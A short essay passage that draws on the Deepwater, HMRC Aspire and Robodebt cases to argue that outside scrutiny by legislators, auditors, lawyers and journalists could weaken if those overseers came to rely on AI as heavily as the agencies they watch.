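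In the government cases, pressure to change course often came from outside the agency that had lost control. Congress held hearings on Deepwater, the Cabinet Office pushed HMRC to leave Aspire, and two people and their lawyers ended Robodebt in court. These outsiders could act because they did not rely on the same supplier for their own judgement. If legislators, auditors, lawyers and journalists all came to rely on AI as heavily as the agencies they watch, a government could lose this outside check without any single agency making an obvious mistake. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* describes the possible result as a public that can no longer understand why its institutions make the decisions they do.
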